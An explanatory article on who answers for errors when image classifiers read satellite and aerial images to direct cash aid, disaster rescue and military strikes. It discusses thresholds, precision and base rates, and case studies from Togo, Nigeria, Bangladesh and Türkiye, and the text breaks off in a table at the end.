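# Accountability for Errors When AI Reads Satellite and Aerial Images to Direct Aid, Disaster Response and Strikes

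## How image classification leads to payments, rescue work and strikes

Governments, charities and armed forces now use software for much of the first reading of the images they collect from satellites, aircraft and drones. An image classifier is software trained on labelled examples to assign a category or score to all or part of an image. It may label a roof as intact or damaged, a district as rich or poor, or a shape on a road as a lorry or a missile launcher. Relief organisations use the results to decide which streets to visit first after an earthquake. Togo's government used a map of estimated poverty to help choose the districts that received emergency cash. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, to detect objects in images and other feeds and to support strike planning.

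When software misclassifies a satellite or aerial image, a family can go without money, a rescue crew can go to the wrong house or a bomb can hit the wrong building. Deciding who is responsible takes care because the software rarely determines the outcome alone. People choose what to photograph, what counts as damage, how high a score must be to prompt action and what that action is, and they often combine the images with other data.

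### From the photograph to a score

Software can assess damage to a building only if someone has obtained a usable image of it. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good research lab that lets analysts with no training in machine learning make damage maps, which estimate how badly each building was damaged in a disaster. When the lab mapped parts of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the satellite images of Black River and 17,000 of the 61,000 in those of Montego Bay. The lab marked these buildings as unknown. Anyone who read "unknown" as "undamaged" would have overlooked most of Black River, even if the classifier had made no mistakes.

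The house also needs an outline on a map. HASTE takes its building outlines from open collections, some of them years old, so a recently built house may be missing. An image from above also cannot show damage inside a building whose roof is still in place.

A label is the category that a person or a survey gave to an example used for training or testing. On HASTE, an analyst labels the post-storm image by drawing shapes around some intact buildings, some damaged ones and some background. The platform then trains a new model on that scene alone, because models trained on past disasters lose accuracy on new ones.

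Damage classifiers also depend on how people define "damaged." Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) introduced a Joint Damage Scale, from 0 for no damage to 3 for destroyed, in *xBD*, a public collection of before-and-after images used to train many damage classifiers. They describe the scale as a best-effort compromise that cannot match the precision of an in-person inspection. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that the scale's flood ratings depend on what surrounds the building. Water surrounding the structure counts as minor damage, and a building surrounded by water or mud counts as major damage. These descriptions are so similar that two careful labellers could easily disagree. Under either, a house with sound walls is labelled damaged because it stands in water. That may suit an agency planning shelters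 but mislead an engineer looking for houses about to collapse.

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible. In HASTE's first method, the model sorts every pixel of the image into background, intact building or damaged building. For each building outline, the platform divides the number of pixels classed as damaged by the number of usable pixels. A house whose outline covers 400 usable pixels, 120 of them classed as damaged, scores 0.30. The platform repeats the calculation with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the outline, to allow for rubble outside the walls and for maps that do not line up exactly with the image.

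That 0.30 is a share of the building's surface, not a 30% chance that the house is damaged. HASTE's second method does estimate the chance of damage. The analyst clicks on a few buildings, and a simple statistical model scores the rest of the scene in seconds. Both methods write their scores into the same field on the map, so map users need to know which kind of score it holds.

### From the score to a decision

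Someone still has to decide whether the house counts as damaged. That requires a threshold, the score above which someone acts on a case. The house goes on the list if the threshold is 0.25 but not if it is 0.50. A low threshold produces more false positives, which are cases the system flags but shouldn't, and a high one produces more false negatives, which are cases it should flag but doesn't. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, which the people in charge of the operation have to judge because nothing in the software can settle it.

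Officials can decide openly and in advance which errors to accept. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) simulates a cash aid scheme with a fixed budget and a poverty line. Paying someone who does not qualify is an inclusion error, and leaving out someone who does is an exclusion error. The agency first sets the highest rate of exclusion error it will accept. The model then gives a range of plausible values for each neighbourhood. The agency excludes neighbourhoods that are confidently above the line, immediately pays those whose whole range lies below it, and surveys the rest to establish whether they qualify. Surveys use money that could have gone out as cash, so a second setting controls how much the agency spends on them. An official who runs such a scheme can explain the settings, whereas someone who accepts a software's default threshold makes the same choice without noticing.

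### A payment, a rescue visit, a missile

The three uses look much alike up to this point, but they differ in what other information comes in before anyone acts, what effects an error has, and whether anyone is likely to notice it.

After Hurricane Ian in 2022, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, worked with a Google team on a classifier called SKAI. The team labelled about 500 buildings as damaged or undamaged, using signs such as stripped shingles and debris, and the software then predicted damage for hundreds of thousands of others. The charity combined these predictions with official poverty data to pick areas that were both poor and badly hit. According to GiveDirectly's *Hurricanes Ian and Fiona (2022)*, enrolment then runs through a phone app for people who receive food benefits. The images therefore helped to choose places but did not establish that any particular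 household had suffered damage, and people without the app could not receive the offer even if their homes were badly damaged. Communications of the ACM reports that 3,500 people were eligible for $700 each and 900 had accepted by October 2022, and that some people may take an unsolicited offer of money for a scam.

The charity used the same approach for its $1,000 payments after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Its head of US programmes told CBS News at the time that staff look for the overlap between damage and poverty. Fortune (2024) reports that after Hurricanes Harvey and Maria in 2017, the charity's staff enrolled people in person, which took weeks, while the newer method takes days. Speed matters to people who have lost their homes, but a worker who enrols people in person can see when neighbours have been left out, and sending notifications through an app removes that check.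 Wrongly excluded households also get no refusal letter, because they never applied. The missed payment is easy to correct, since a later round can still reach them.

A rescue crew is more likely to discover that a map has wrongly flagged a house than that it has missed one. Robinson and colleagues call their maps "prioritization aids for response and recovery, not a replacement for field validation". The map sets the order of visits, and people on the ground check the damage. If the map wrongly flags a house as damaged, the crew loses time but discovers the mistake on arrival. If it misses a house with people under the rubble, the crew goes elsewhere and may not learn of the mistake until it is too late to help them.

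On paper, military practice puts more steps between a detection and an attack. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six for targets that come up outside the day's plan: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An image classifier's detection belongs to the find step and produces only a potential target. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at the object to confirm what it is and where it is. After tracking it, they move to the target step, where they check it against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list of protected places, consider the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval to attack. The US Air Force's June 2026 instruction, *Support to Unit Level Targeting*, also makes the commander's decision a separate phase of the wider targeting cycle.

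The steps can also be done faster. The doctrine allows for targets that staff must deal with in minutes, and it accepts that less time means more risk to civilians and friendly forces. When the aircraft that spots the target also carries the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and approval may also be quick.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, found that the law sets no figure for how certain an attacker must be. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Neither the treaty nor the Red Cross commentary on it specifies how much doubt triggers these presumptions. The Red Cross's later guidance refers to the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and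 the probable harm from a mistake. Britain has said that only "substantial doubt" counts. The US Defense Department does not accept the two presumptions as customary law, though it rules out attacks on merely speculative grounds. So a classifier score of 0.9, or even 0.99, does not make a strike lawful by itself, and a commander has to weigh it with the other circumstances.

A strike cannot be undone. It is also less likely than a rescue visit to reveal an error, because the assess step compares the result with the effect the commander wanted. If the crew meant to destroy a building and did, the strike can look successful even if the building was a clinic.

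### Counting the errors

Anyone who has to approve such a system will receive figures for how well it works, and a few definitions make them readable. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags. In symbols, with TP for true positives (correctly flagged cases), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

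recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Medical papers call recall "sensitivity". Mapmakers call it "producer's accuracy" and call precision "user's accuracy". Plain accuracy is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that the system gets right. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases examined in which the thing sought is present.

If a storm destroys 500 of a town's 10,000 buildings, a classifier that finds 80% of destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 400 destroyed buildings and 475 standing ones. Of the 875 flagged buildings, 46% are destroyed. In a town of the same size where the storm destroyed 4,000 buildings, the same classifier would flag 3,200 destroyed buildings and 300 standing ones, so 91% of the flagged buildings would be destroyed.

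| | 500 destroyed | 4,000 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed and flagged | 400 | 3,200 |
| Destroyed, not flagged | 100 | 800 |
| Standing but flagged | 475 | 300 |
| Standing, not flagged | 9,025 | 5,700 |
| Total flagged | 875 | 3,500 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 46% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 89% |

The software is the same in both towns, but its precision doubles in the second because there are more destroyed buildings to find and fewer standing ones to flag by mistake. Its accuracy falls, so a buyer who compared the towns on accuracy alone would think the system did better in the first, where most of its flags are wrong. Even a program that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate there. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, notes that accuracy is weighted towards the more common class and can be uninformative when the classes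 are very unequal in size.

Among the buildings the classifier did not flag, 100 of 9,125 are destroyed in the first town (about one in 90) and 800 of 6,500 in the second (about one in eight). Where destruction is widespread, a crew can trust the list of flagged buildings but has good reason to worry about the unflagged ones.

Precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of negative cases that the system wrongly flags). With the figures above, precision reaches one half only when about 6% of the buildings are destroyed. The share of buildings hit varies widely between real disasters. Robinson and colleagues flagged 12% of the buildings not hidden by cloud on the Venezuelan coast after the earthquakes of June 2026. In Black River, they estimated that the hurricane had damaged 62% of the buildings large enough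 to assess.

Military targets can be a much smaller share of the buildings searched. If 10 buildings in a city of 10,000 hold a command post, the same classifier would flag 8 of them and about 500 others, so less than 2% of its flags would be correct. The flags may still help an analyst decide where to look next, but they would be far too unreliable to justify an attack. A buyer could not detect this problem from a recall of 80% on the supplier's data sheet.

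All these figures also depend on knowing which buildings are really destroyed. This knowledge is usually called ground truth, and in practice it means the best available independent record, such as a household survey or an on-site inspection. Foody's *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) treats perfect ground truth as largely a myth. Records usually come from experts looking at images, and experts disagree. In one study of Amazonian land cover that Foody cites, they agreed 92% of the time on primary forest but only 49% on second-growth forest.

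Small errors in the record matter most when the thing being looked for is rare. Suppose the storm destroyed 100 of the 10,000 buildings, and inspectors judge 86% of buildings correctly, whether destroyed or standing. They will record 86 of the destroyed buildings as destroyed, along with 1,386 standing ones. The record then shows nearly 15% of buildings destroyed, when the true figure is 1%. Against this record, a good classifier seems to perform very badly, because most of the "destroyed" buildings it fails to flag are standing. In Foody's simulations, a true recall of 85% could appear as 15%.

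The bias can also run the other way and make a classifier look better than it is, which is more dangerous for someone about to approve a system. This happens when the record and the classifier tend to err on the same cases. Foody expects it where the people who make the record work from images much like those the software used. Robinson and colleagues state that their validation samples mostly come from analysts reading the imagery, so their precision and recall measure agreement with an expert's reading. A check against data collected on the ground is better evidence of accuracy, even if it gives lower figures. In one such check, *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) compares its map of the March 2023 tornado damage in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, with ground data and reports a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.80.

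### What accountability requires

Officials can use error rates to estimate how often to expect mistakes, but not to determine whether anyone has to answer for them. The word "accountability" often obscures this second question because people use it for any good quality an institution might have. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, defines it more narrowly, in a way that can be checked, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify what it did. The forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, ombudsman or professional body, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

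Two features of the definition matter for classifiers. First, consequences must be possible, but they need not follow every time, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a victim compensated. Second, openness is not enough. Microsoft's lab publishes its damage maps for anyone to download, often with estimates of their error. A forum can use this information, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to explain why a district went without help.

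Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people shape what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what. He writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and a threshold that no one remembers setting would fit the second phrase. The path from image to action may involve a satellite company, the people who drew the labels, the engineers who trained the model, whoever set the threshold and whoever gave the order, and each can truthfully say that the others mattered more.

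Accountability here requires three things. The first is a named decision-maker for each step that involved judgement, above all setting the threshold and giving final approval. In a military chain this includes the person who holds the authority to engage on the day, because US Air Force doctrine lets the air commander delegate it to a lower level. The second is a record, made at the time, of which image the staff used, when the satellite or aircraft took it, how they defined the labels, which version of the model ran, what score it gave, what other information the decision-maker had and what that person decided. The third is a forum that can both examine the record and question the decision-maker. An inquiry without access to secret imagery cannot check a commander's answers, and an engineer who holds the complete log may have no power to question anybody.

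The record also has to cover the cases the system did not flag. An auditor who receives only the list of payments can find households that were paid by mistake, but not households that were wrongly left out.

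## Checking a poverty map before it decides who is paid

A poverty map shows estimated wealth or consumption for every small area of a country. Governments want such maps because household surveys reach so few places. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, report that a large national survey in 2018 reached only 13.8% of Nigeria's 8,808 wards. A model trained on the surveyed places can produce estimates for the rest. Before using those estimates to decide who is paid, an official needs to know how often they are wrong and who loses money as a result.

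### From household survey to map

The labels come from household interviews, usually from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the US Agency for International Development has funded in many poorer countries. Interviewers visit clusters of households, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and ask what each household owns. Analysts combine each household's answers into a single wealth score, called an asset index, and average the scores over the cluster. They then train a model to predict this average from satellite images of the cluster's published location. The images only roughly match the places where the interviews happened, because the survey programme shifts each published location by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 kilometres in the countryside to protect respondents' privacy.

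Togo and Nigeria both relied on a map that Joshua Blumenstock of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues built in this way. It predicts the relative wealth of every square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres from images and data on mobile connectivity and terrain. *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, a summary that the researchers published in January 2021 through the research group Innovations for Poverty Action, explains the patterns involved: metal roofs and good roads go with wealth, and certain kinds of terrain and weather go with poverty. But a roof is evidence of what a family could once afford, and it looks the same from above if a lockdown takes away the family's income.

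Officials choose districts, not squares, so the researchers average the squares in each district and give more weight to those where more people live:

district score = sum of (population × score) over its squares / total population

If 900 people in a district live in a square that scores −0.5 and 100 live in a square that scores 1.5, the district's population-weighted average is −0.3, and every household in it gets that score. This limits accuracy even with perfect information. Smythe and Blumenstock simulated a rule that chose Nigerian wards using the same survey they used to judge it. The rule still made mistakes because some comfortable households live in the poorest wards and some poor households live in rich ones.

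Developers usually test a map by training the model on some surveyed places and predicting the rest, and the measured accuracy depends on which places they hold back. Neighbouring villages tend to be similar in wealth and appearance, so test villages scattered among the training villages are easier to predict than a region without surveys. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) measures how much reported accuracy changes in Sri Lanka when the test holds back whole groups of neighbouring divisions, or entire provinces. It also finds that prediction errors are associated with sharp differences in wealth between neighbouring areas. Scattered testing is reasonable for a country with its own survey, such as Nigeria. Holding back whole regions is the relevant test for Togo, because its scores came from a model trained on surveys of neighbouring countries.

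### Togo: images for districts, phone records for people

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, soon after its first COVID-19 cases. The first phase used no images. The government paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital, Lomé, who were listed in the voter register with an informal occupation such as hairdresser or taxi driver. It then worked with GiveDirectly to extend the payments to the rural poor, but it had no list of who was poor, and the 2011 census had not asked about income or belongings. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2021) describe the method they designed for this second phase in *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance*.

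The satellite map ranked the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The government decided to pay people in the poorest 100, a number it chose to reach the poorest villages without concentrating on a few regions. It used the voter register to assign people to cantons. Within those 100 cantons, phone records determined who received money. In September 2020 the researchers surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers, matched the answers to each person's history of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments, and trained a second model to estimate consumption from that history. Registrants qualified if the model put their consumption below $1.25 a day. The available money covered about 57,000 people. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a case study from a poverty research network, gives a later total of 138,500.

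The researchers could make only a rough check of the canton ranking, because Togo had no recent survey that was representative of single cantons. They compared it with average consumption in a national survey from 2018–19 and found a correlation of 0.57, which means the scores account for about a third of the variation in surveyed consumption. Some of the mismatch may come from the survey, since interviewers visited few households in each canton. Some may also come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was tested in and those it is used in, because signs of wealth may differ between neighbouring countries. IPA's summary mentions only a "large, nationally-representative household survey", which an official in Lomé could easily have assumed was Togolese.

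Aiken and colleagues then compared ways of choosing whom to pay. The budget covered 29% of those who registered, so they simulated paying 29% of the people in a survey under each rule and counted how many of the poorest 29% the rule missed. Each person paid by mistake takes the place of one of the poorest 29%, so the inclusion and exclusion errors are equal. They ran the comparison on the phone survey from the 100 chosen cantons, and again on the 2018–19 survey for a hypothetical nationwide programme.

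| Rule for choosing who is paid | Exclusion error, 100 chosen cantons | Exclusion error, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-record model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts, ranked by survey) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons (ranked by the satellite map) | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
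| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index from a household survey | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model beat the area rules that the government was considering, but it still missed about half of the poorest people. Aiken and colleagues report that it made 4–21% fewer exclusion errors. In the chosen cantons, the model missed 53% of the poorest people and the area rules missed 67%, so "21% fewer" means 14 fewer people missed in every 100 of the poorest. Nationwide, the model missed 50% and the area rules missed 52%, a 4% reduction.

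Within the 100 cantons, the satellite map did barely better than drawing lots. But the map had already helped the government choose those cantons, and across the whole country, choosing by canton cut the exclusion error from 71% to 52%. Neither column measures the combined error of choosing cantons and then choosing people within them. A destitute family in the canton ranked 101st could not be paid, and it does not appear in the first column because the researchers surveyed only people whose phone use placed them in the chosen cantons.

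The measure of poverty in the first column is weak as well. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so the researchers estimated it with a proxy means test, a formula that predicts consumption from facts such as family size and belongings. The formula explained about 48% of the variation in consumption in the 2018–19 survey. People count as poor in the first column if the formula predicts that they are, and the researchers trained the phone model to reproduce those same predictions. The formula includes prefecture, which may help to explain why choosing by prefecture beat choosing by canton in that column. The nationwide column uses measured consumption. It also includes a proxy means test covering every household, which Togo did not have. That test would have missed 37% of the poorest, and this is a best case because the formula was new and was tested on the survey used to build it.

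### People without a score

All these error rates cover only people with phones. In the 2018–19 survey, 85% of households had a phone, but only 65% of individuals did, including 71% of men and 33% of women in rural areas. The individual figures are more useful here because Novissi paid individuals through mobile money. According to IPA's summary, someone without a phone could buy a SIM card and register on a neighbour's handset. But the model could only score numbers that had made at least one call or sent one text between March and September 2020, and 27% of the SIM cards that registered in November and December had no such activity.

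Applicants also needed a voter card, which between 83% and 98% of adults had, depending on which population estimate is right. They had to hear of the programme and complete a short phone menu. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. The average registration took four attempts.

These obstacles overlap, so multiplying the percentages would overstate the loss. Aiken and colleagues instead followed the poorest 29% of the people in their phone survey through the whole process. Of every 100, about 60 tried to register, 47 completed the registration and 29 were then selected by the phone model. An audit of the model alone would find only the people who registered but were not selected, about 19 of every 100. The count also leaves out everyone who had no phone.

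The researchers who designed the method also measured its errors. The survey data used to check it came from a separate body, Togo's national statistics institute, but both surveys were done before the rural payments began in November 2020, so the results are simulations rather than a count of who was actually paid or refused. The researchers had planned to interview beneficiaries, neighbours and village leaders in person in 2021, but postponed this indefinitely when COVID-19 returned. The government hired Ernst & Young as external auditors and the team ran a call centre, but the error rates above are the researchers' own. J-PAL reports that recipients ended up with better food security and mental health, which is evidence that the money helped those who got it but does not show how many poorer people did not get it.

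### Nigeria: a stronger test and a gap in the record

Smythe and Blumenstock had better data for checking a satellite map, a separate survey of 22,110 Nigerian households that nobody had used to train it. In early 2020, the best poverty data available to the Nigerian government went no lower than the 37 states. The researchers used the separate survey to test two ways of ranking wards. One was the satellite map, and the other was the 2018 survey of 40,427 households, with values filled in for wards that interviewers had not visited.

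At ward level, the satellite map's correlation with the second survey was 0.77, about the same as the 2018 survey's in the few wards it covered. In the 1,552 test wards that the 2018 survey had missed, the map's correlation was 0.76, so it performed about as well where it had no local training data. The researchers then simulated a programme that paid every household in the chosen wards, with enough money for 7.3 million people. With the map, 92% of payments went to poor people and about 600,000 people who were not poor were paid, compared with 79% and 1.56 million under the survey rule.

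Compared with the survey rule, the map reduced inclusion errors by 62% and exclusion errors by 1.4%. Exclusion errors barely fell because 73.5 million Nigerians were poor and the hypothetical budget would reach only a tenth of them, so either rule left out more than 66 million. Where the 2018 survey had data, it was as precise as the map (92% each). The map's advantage was its wider coverage, so a government with a fuller survey would gain less from it. Both rules did much worse at finding the extremely poor, who received 41% of the payments under the map and 31% under the survey rule. Both also paid too few households headed by women, as did a rule using the test survey itself. The map was less accurate in very remote regions.

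Smythe and Blumenstock write that the government, relying partly on this analysis, used the maps to choose wards for its COVID-19 Rapid Response Registration cash transfers, which began in mid-January 2021 and eventually reached one million recipients. The paper's abstract refers to "millions of the extreme poor", but J-PAL also gives one million, which is the safer figure. Both accounts come from the researchers or from a network to which Blumenstock belongs, so neither is as strong as a government payment record. As in Togo, the people who designed the maps also checked them, and the figures from those checks describe simulated payments.

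The headline results cover the whole country, but the cash transfers were for the urban poor. Smythe and Blumenstock evaluated urban areas separately in an appendix, and an approving official should have asked for that result first, because such maps can be weakest in cities.

### Errors that follow a pattern

*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) tested how well models trained on satellite images and survey data from ten countries, including Nigeria, ranked places by wealth. Across whole countries, the rank correlation with the surveys was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was between 0.51 and 0.74 among urban places alone, and between 0.40 and 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country the model did substantially worse within towns, within the countryside or within both than it did overall. In Nigeria it did worse in towns than in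 the countryside, although it was a simpler model than the one used for the payments.

The reason seems to be that much of what a model extracts from images is whether a place is built up. Towns are richer than villages on average, so a model that does little more than distinguish the two can score well nationally. It has much less information for judging which of two city neighbourhoods is poorer. Novissi used images for the easier task of ranking cantons across the country, and used other data to choose between neighbours.

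A second weakness comes from how the models learn. Training rewards a small average error, so when the images are ambiguous the safest prediction lies near the values the model has met most often. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, give the example of a place with a true score of 80 that resembles thousands of places scoring about 70. The model will predict something closer to 70. At the other end of the scale the poorest places look less poor than they are. Pettersson and colleagues describe the pull with a straight line:

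predicted score = *k* × true score + *m* + random error, with *k* between 0 and 1

Suppose a map's prediction is, on average, 0.7 times a place's true score plus 12, where lower scores mean poorer places and the average score is 40. An average place is still predicted to score 40, but a village with a true score of 10 is predicted to score 19. If aid goes to places with predicted scores below 15, that village and most others like it won't receive any. The map's overall accuracy may still be high.

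To correct the map, estimate *k* and *m* on surveyed places held back from training and run the line backwards, which here gives (19 − 12) / 0.7 = 10. This needs no new survey, which matters because Pettersson and colleagues expect cuts at the US Agency for International Development to end most collection of new survey data. However, dividing by 0.7 makes the random errors about 1.4 times larger. The team also tested Tweedie's correction, which does not assume a straight line and adjusts each prediction according to how densely other predictions cluster around it. They built both corrections for researchers who use maps to measure the effects of aid. For choosing recipients, the straight-line correction helps only when eligibility depends on a fixed poverty line. It does not change the order of places, so a list of the 100 poorest cantons would be the same before and after.

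Correcting the predictions for towns and villages separately does change the order of places on the map, and there is a case for doing so. In simulations of aid to the poorest fifth of places, the ten-country study by Aiken and colleagues found that rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points too little in eight countries, where wealth closely follows urbanisation or the models' tendency to predict values too close to the average has the larger effect. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much, because the models predicted that built-up places were rich and missed poor people in cities. Shifting the predictions so that urban and rural averages matched the surveys moved aid towards the countryside in every country. This helped in many of them, but it made the bias worse in the Philippines and the United States and created a new one in Mexico. Setting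 separate cut-offs for urban and rural places worked better and brought the allocation close to what the surveys would have produced. Both remedies failed when the researchers had to infer from the images which places were urban, so a country that uses either one needs a reliable official classification of every place on the map.

Correcting these biases would still leave considerable uncertainty. *Beyond Point Predictions* trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth, near the top of published results. Yet for a typical neighbourhood, the range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time was 28.7 points wide on a scale of 0 to 100. Centred on the average, that range runs from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with a television and a refrigerator. With a poverty line at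 20, sorting neighbourhoods by the model's best estimate missed 20% of the poor ones and wrongly labelled 13% of the others as poor. The 90% rate is guaranteed only on average, across neighbourhoods like those used to set the ranges, so a distribution shift would make the ranges less reliable too.

### When the yardstick has flaws of its own

All of these checks compare one estimate with another. In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) object to the usual procedure of comparing a map's figures for small areas with survey figures for the same areas, because the survey figures are right on average but can be imprecise for any one area. This imprecision affected the Nigerian results. When Smythe and Blumenstock kept only the wards where the test survey had more than 20 households, the same map's correlation with the survey rose from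 0.77 to 0.87.

Noise of this kind usually makes a map look worse than it is, but the shared errors that Foody warned of can make it look better. The Nigerian test used different households from the training data, but the researchers scored them on the same kind of asset index and defined the poor as those at the bottom. A family that owns a television and has nothing to eat counts as well off in both surveys, so the mistake doesn't show up in the test. For this reason, the Sri Lankan study treats agreement with an asset index separately from agreement with consumption. Areas that interviewers avoided in both surveys would also be missing from both the training data and the test.

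Corral Rodas and colleagues replaced the usual check with a comparison against what they treat as the true poverty rates. On that test, machine-learning maps could perform about as well as traditional ones, which need more data. But the version closest to existing practice, which uses only public geographic data, did poorly and did not beat the traditional methods in simulations of aid. This seems at odds with the Nigerian result, partly because the alternatives differed: a traditional map needs detailed data that Nigeria did not have in 2020, and Smythe and Blumenstock compared their map with an incomplete survey. On the World Bank's blog, Corral, Henderson and Segovia advise caution with maps made from geographic data alone and extra effort in checking them. An official who has a recent census and survey should therefore also ask for the traditional map before approving the satellite one.

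### Bangladesh: records, questionnaires and neighbours

Few studies have compared digital methods with the usual alternatives in the same villages. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) did so in Cox's Bazar, in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in communities that host Rohingya refugees. The researchers listed 106,000 households, interviewed a random 5,006 of them about everything they consumed, and obtained phone records for those who consented. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, they also brought together 12 to 25 residents from different walks of life to identify the poorest households.

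The aim was to find the poorest 21%. A proxy means test missed 48% of them, the phone model 68%, the residents 74%, and a random draw would have missed 79%. An index of deprivation by area, built partly from night-time lights and the extent of built-up land, missed 76%, and using it for single villages or neighbourhoods did not improve it. Within three sub-districts where poor and less poor families live side by side, information about places was almost no help in finding the poorest, which fits the weakness the ten-country study found.

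The residents' result needs some caution because the researchers judged every method by consumption per person, but had asked the residents to identify households of the lowest social and economic standing. The residents chose widows and widowers more often than the phone model or the questionnaire did. They may have known about hardships that a consumption survey does not capture, in which case some of their "errors" are disagreements about who is poor. The proxy means test also had favourable conditions, since the researchers fitted it to fresh data from the same villages, whereas tests used in real programmes become outdated. *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024) puts the usual inclusion and exclusion errors of questionnaire and community methods at 35% to 55% when a programme aims at the poorest fifth.

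Across twelve programmes that Aiken reviews, proxy means testing, which relies on a questionnaire, cost a median of $4.00 per household screened, and community selection cost $2.20. Screening an extra household with phone records costs very little, so a programme that must screen a whole country to hand out a small budget may do more good with phone records, even though they are less accurate. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that this is true of up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. The remaining programmes would do better with one of the established methods.

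This evaluation was also partly in-house. Aiken and Blumenstock had developed the phone method in earlier work, and GiveDirectly, which ran the payments, helped fund the study. In the study's favour, the consumption interviews took place in March 2023, before the researchers had the phone records the selection model depended on, and the team ranked its own method well below the questionnaire. Less is public about the next deployment, a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi. J-PAL reports that the pilot cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, cut operating costs by 40% and reached 12,800 households, but it gives no exclusion error.

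## Checking a damage map before it directs disaster aid

Officials have to check a damage map much faster than a poverty map, which a government can test months before it pays anyone. A damage map shows destruction from the past few days, rescue crews and aid agencies want it immediately, and the inspectors whose records could show whether it is right have usually not reached the area yet. The official who approves it must therefore judge it mainly by how accurate similar maps were in earlier disasters and by the few checks a team can make in a day.

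### What two images from above can show

Many damage classifiers compare an image from before the disaster with one from after it. In training, the model learns from labeled buildings which differences between the two images go with which degree of damage. The earlier image shows where buildings stood, including any that have vanished, and helps the model avoid counting a roof that was already missing as storm damage. Robinson and colleagues note that the earlier image may be years old or may not exist. Their platform, HASTE, therefore needs only the later image.

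A satellite image shows little of a house except its roof. Floodwater can ruin every room and drain away before the satellite passes. An earthquake can crush the ground floor and leave the roof intact one storey lower, and a wall can fall in under the eaves without changing the view from above. More training examples would not help a model detect this damage, because the image doesn't show it.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes the International Working Group on Satellite-based Emergency Mapping's scale, which runs from "destroyed" through "damaged" and "possibly damaged" to "no visible damage". The last label allows for damage that the images don't show. The lowest label on the Joint Damage Scale is "no damage", and someone who reads that on a flood map could easily conclude that a family can go home.

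### Türkiye: two maps of the same hospitals

After two earthquakes struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria in February 2023, Microsoft and its partners mapped the damage in several Turkish cities, as did Google Research with the UN World Food Programme. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, tested whether responders could use either map to identify seriously damaged health facilities. The researchers work at US medical research centres and the aid charity Direct Relief, and had not built either map.

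The researchers located 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun on both maps. The Microsoft map gave the share of each building's outline that looked damaged, and the researchers counted a building as damaged if that share was above 40%. The Google map marked each building with a point and a damage verdict, using a threshold its developers had set for each city. The Turkish Nephrological Institute supplied records from the ground for the dialysis centres. For the hospitals, two of the researchers looked at satellite images and agreed on a verdict. The team could not get damage records for the pharmacies.

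The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Microsoft map | Google map |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged hospitals found, out of 3 (judged from images) | 3 | 2 |
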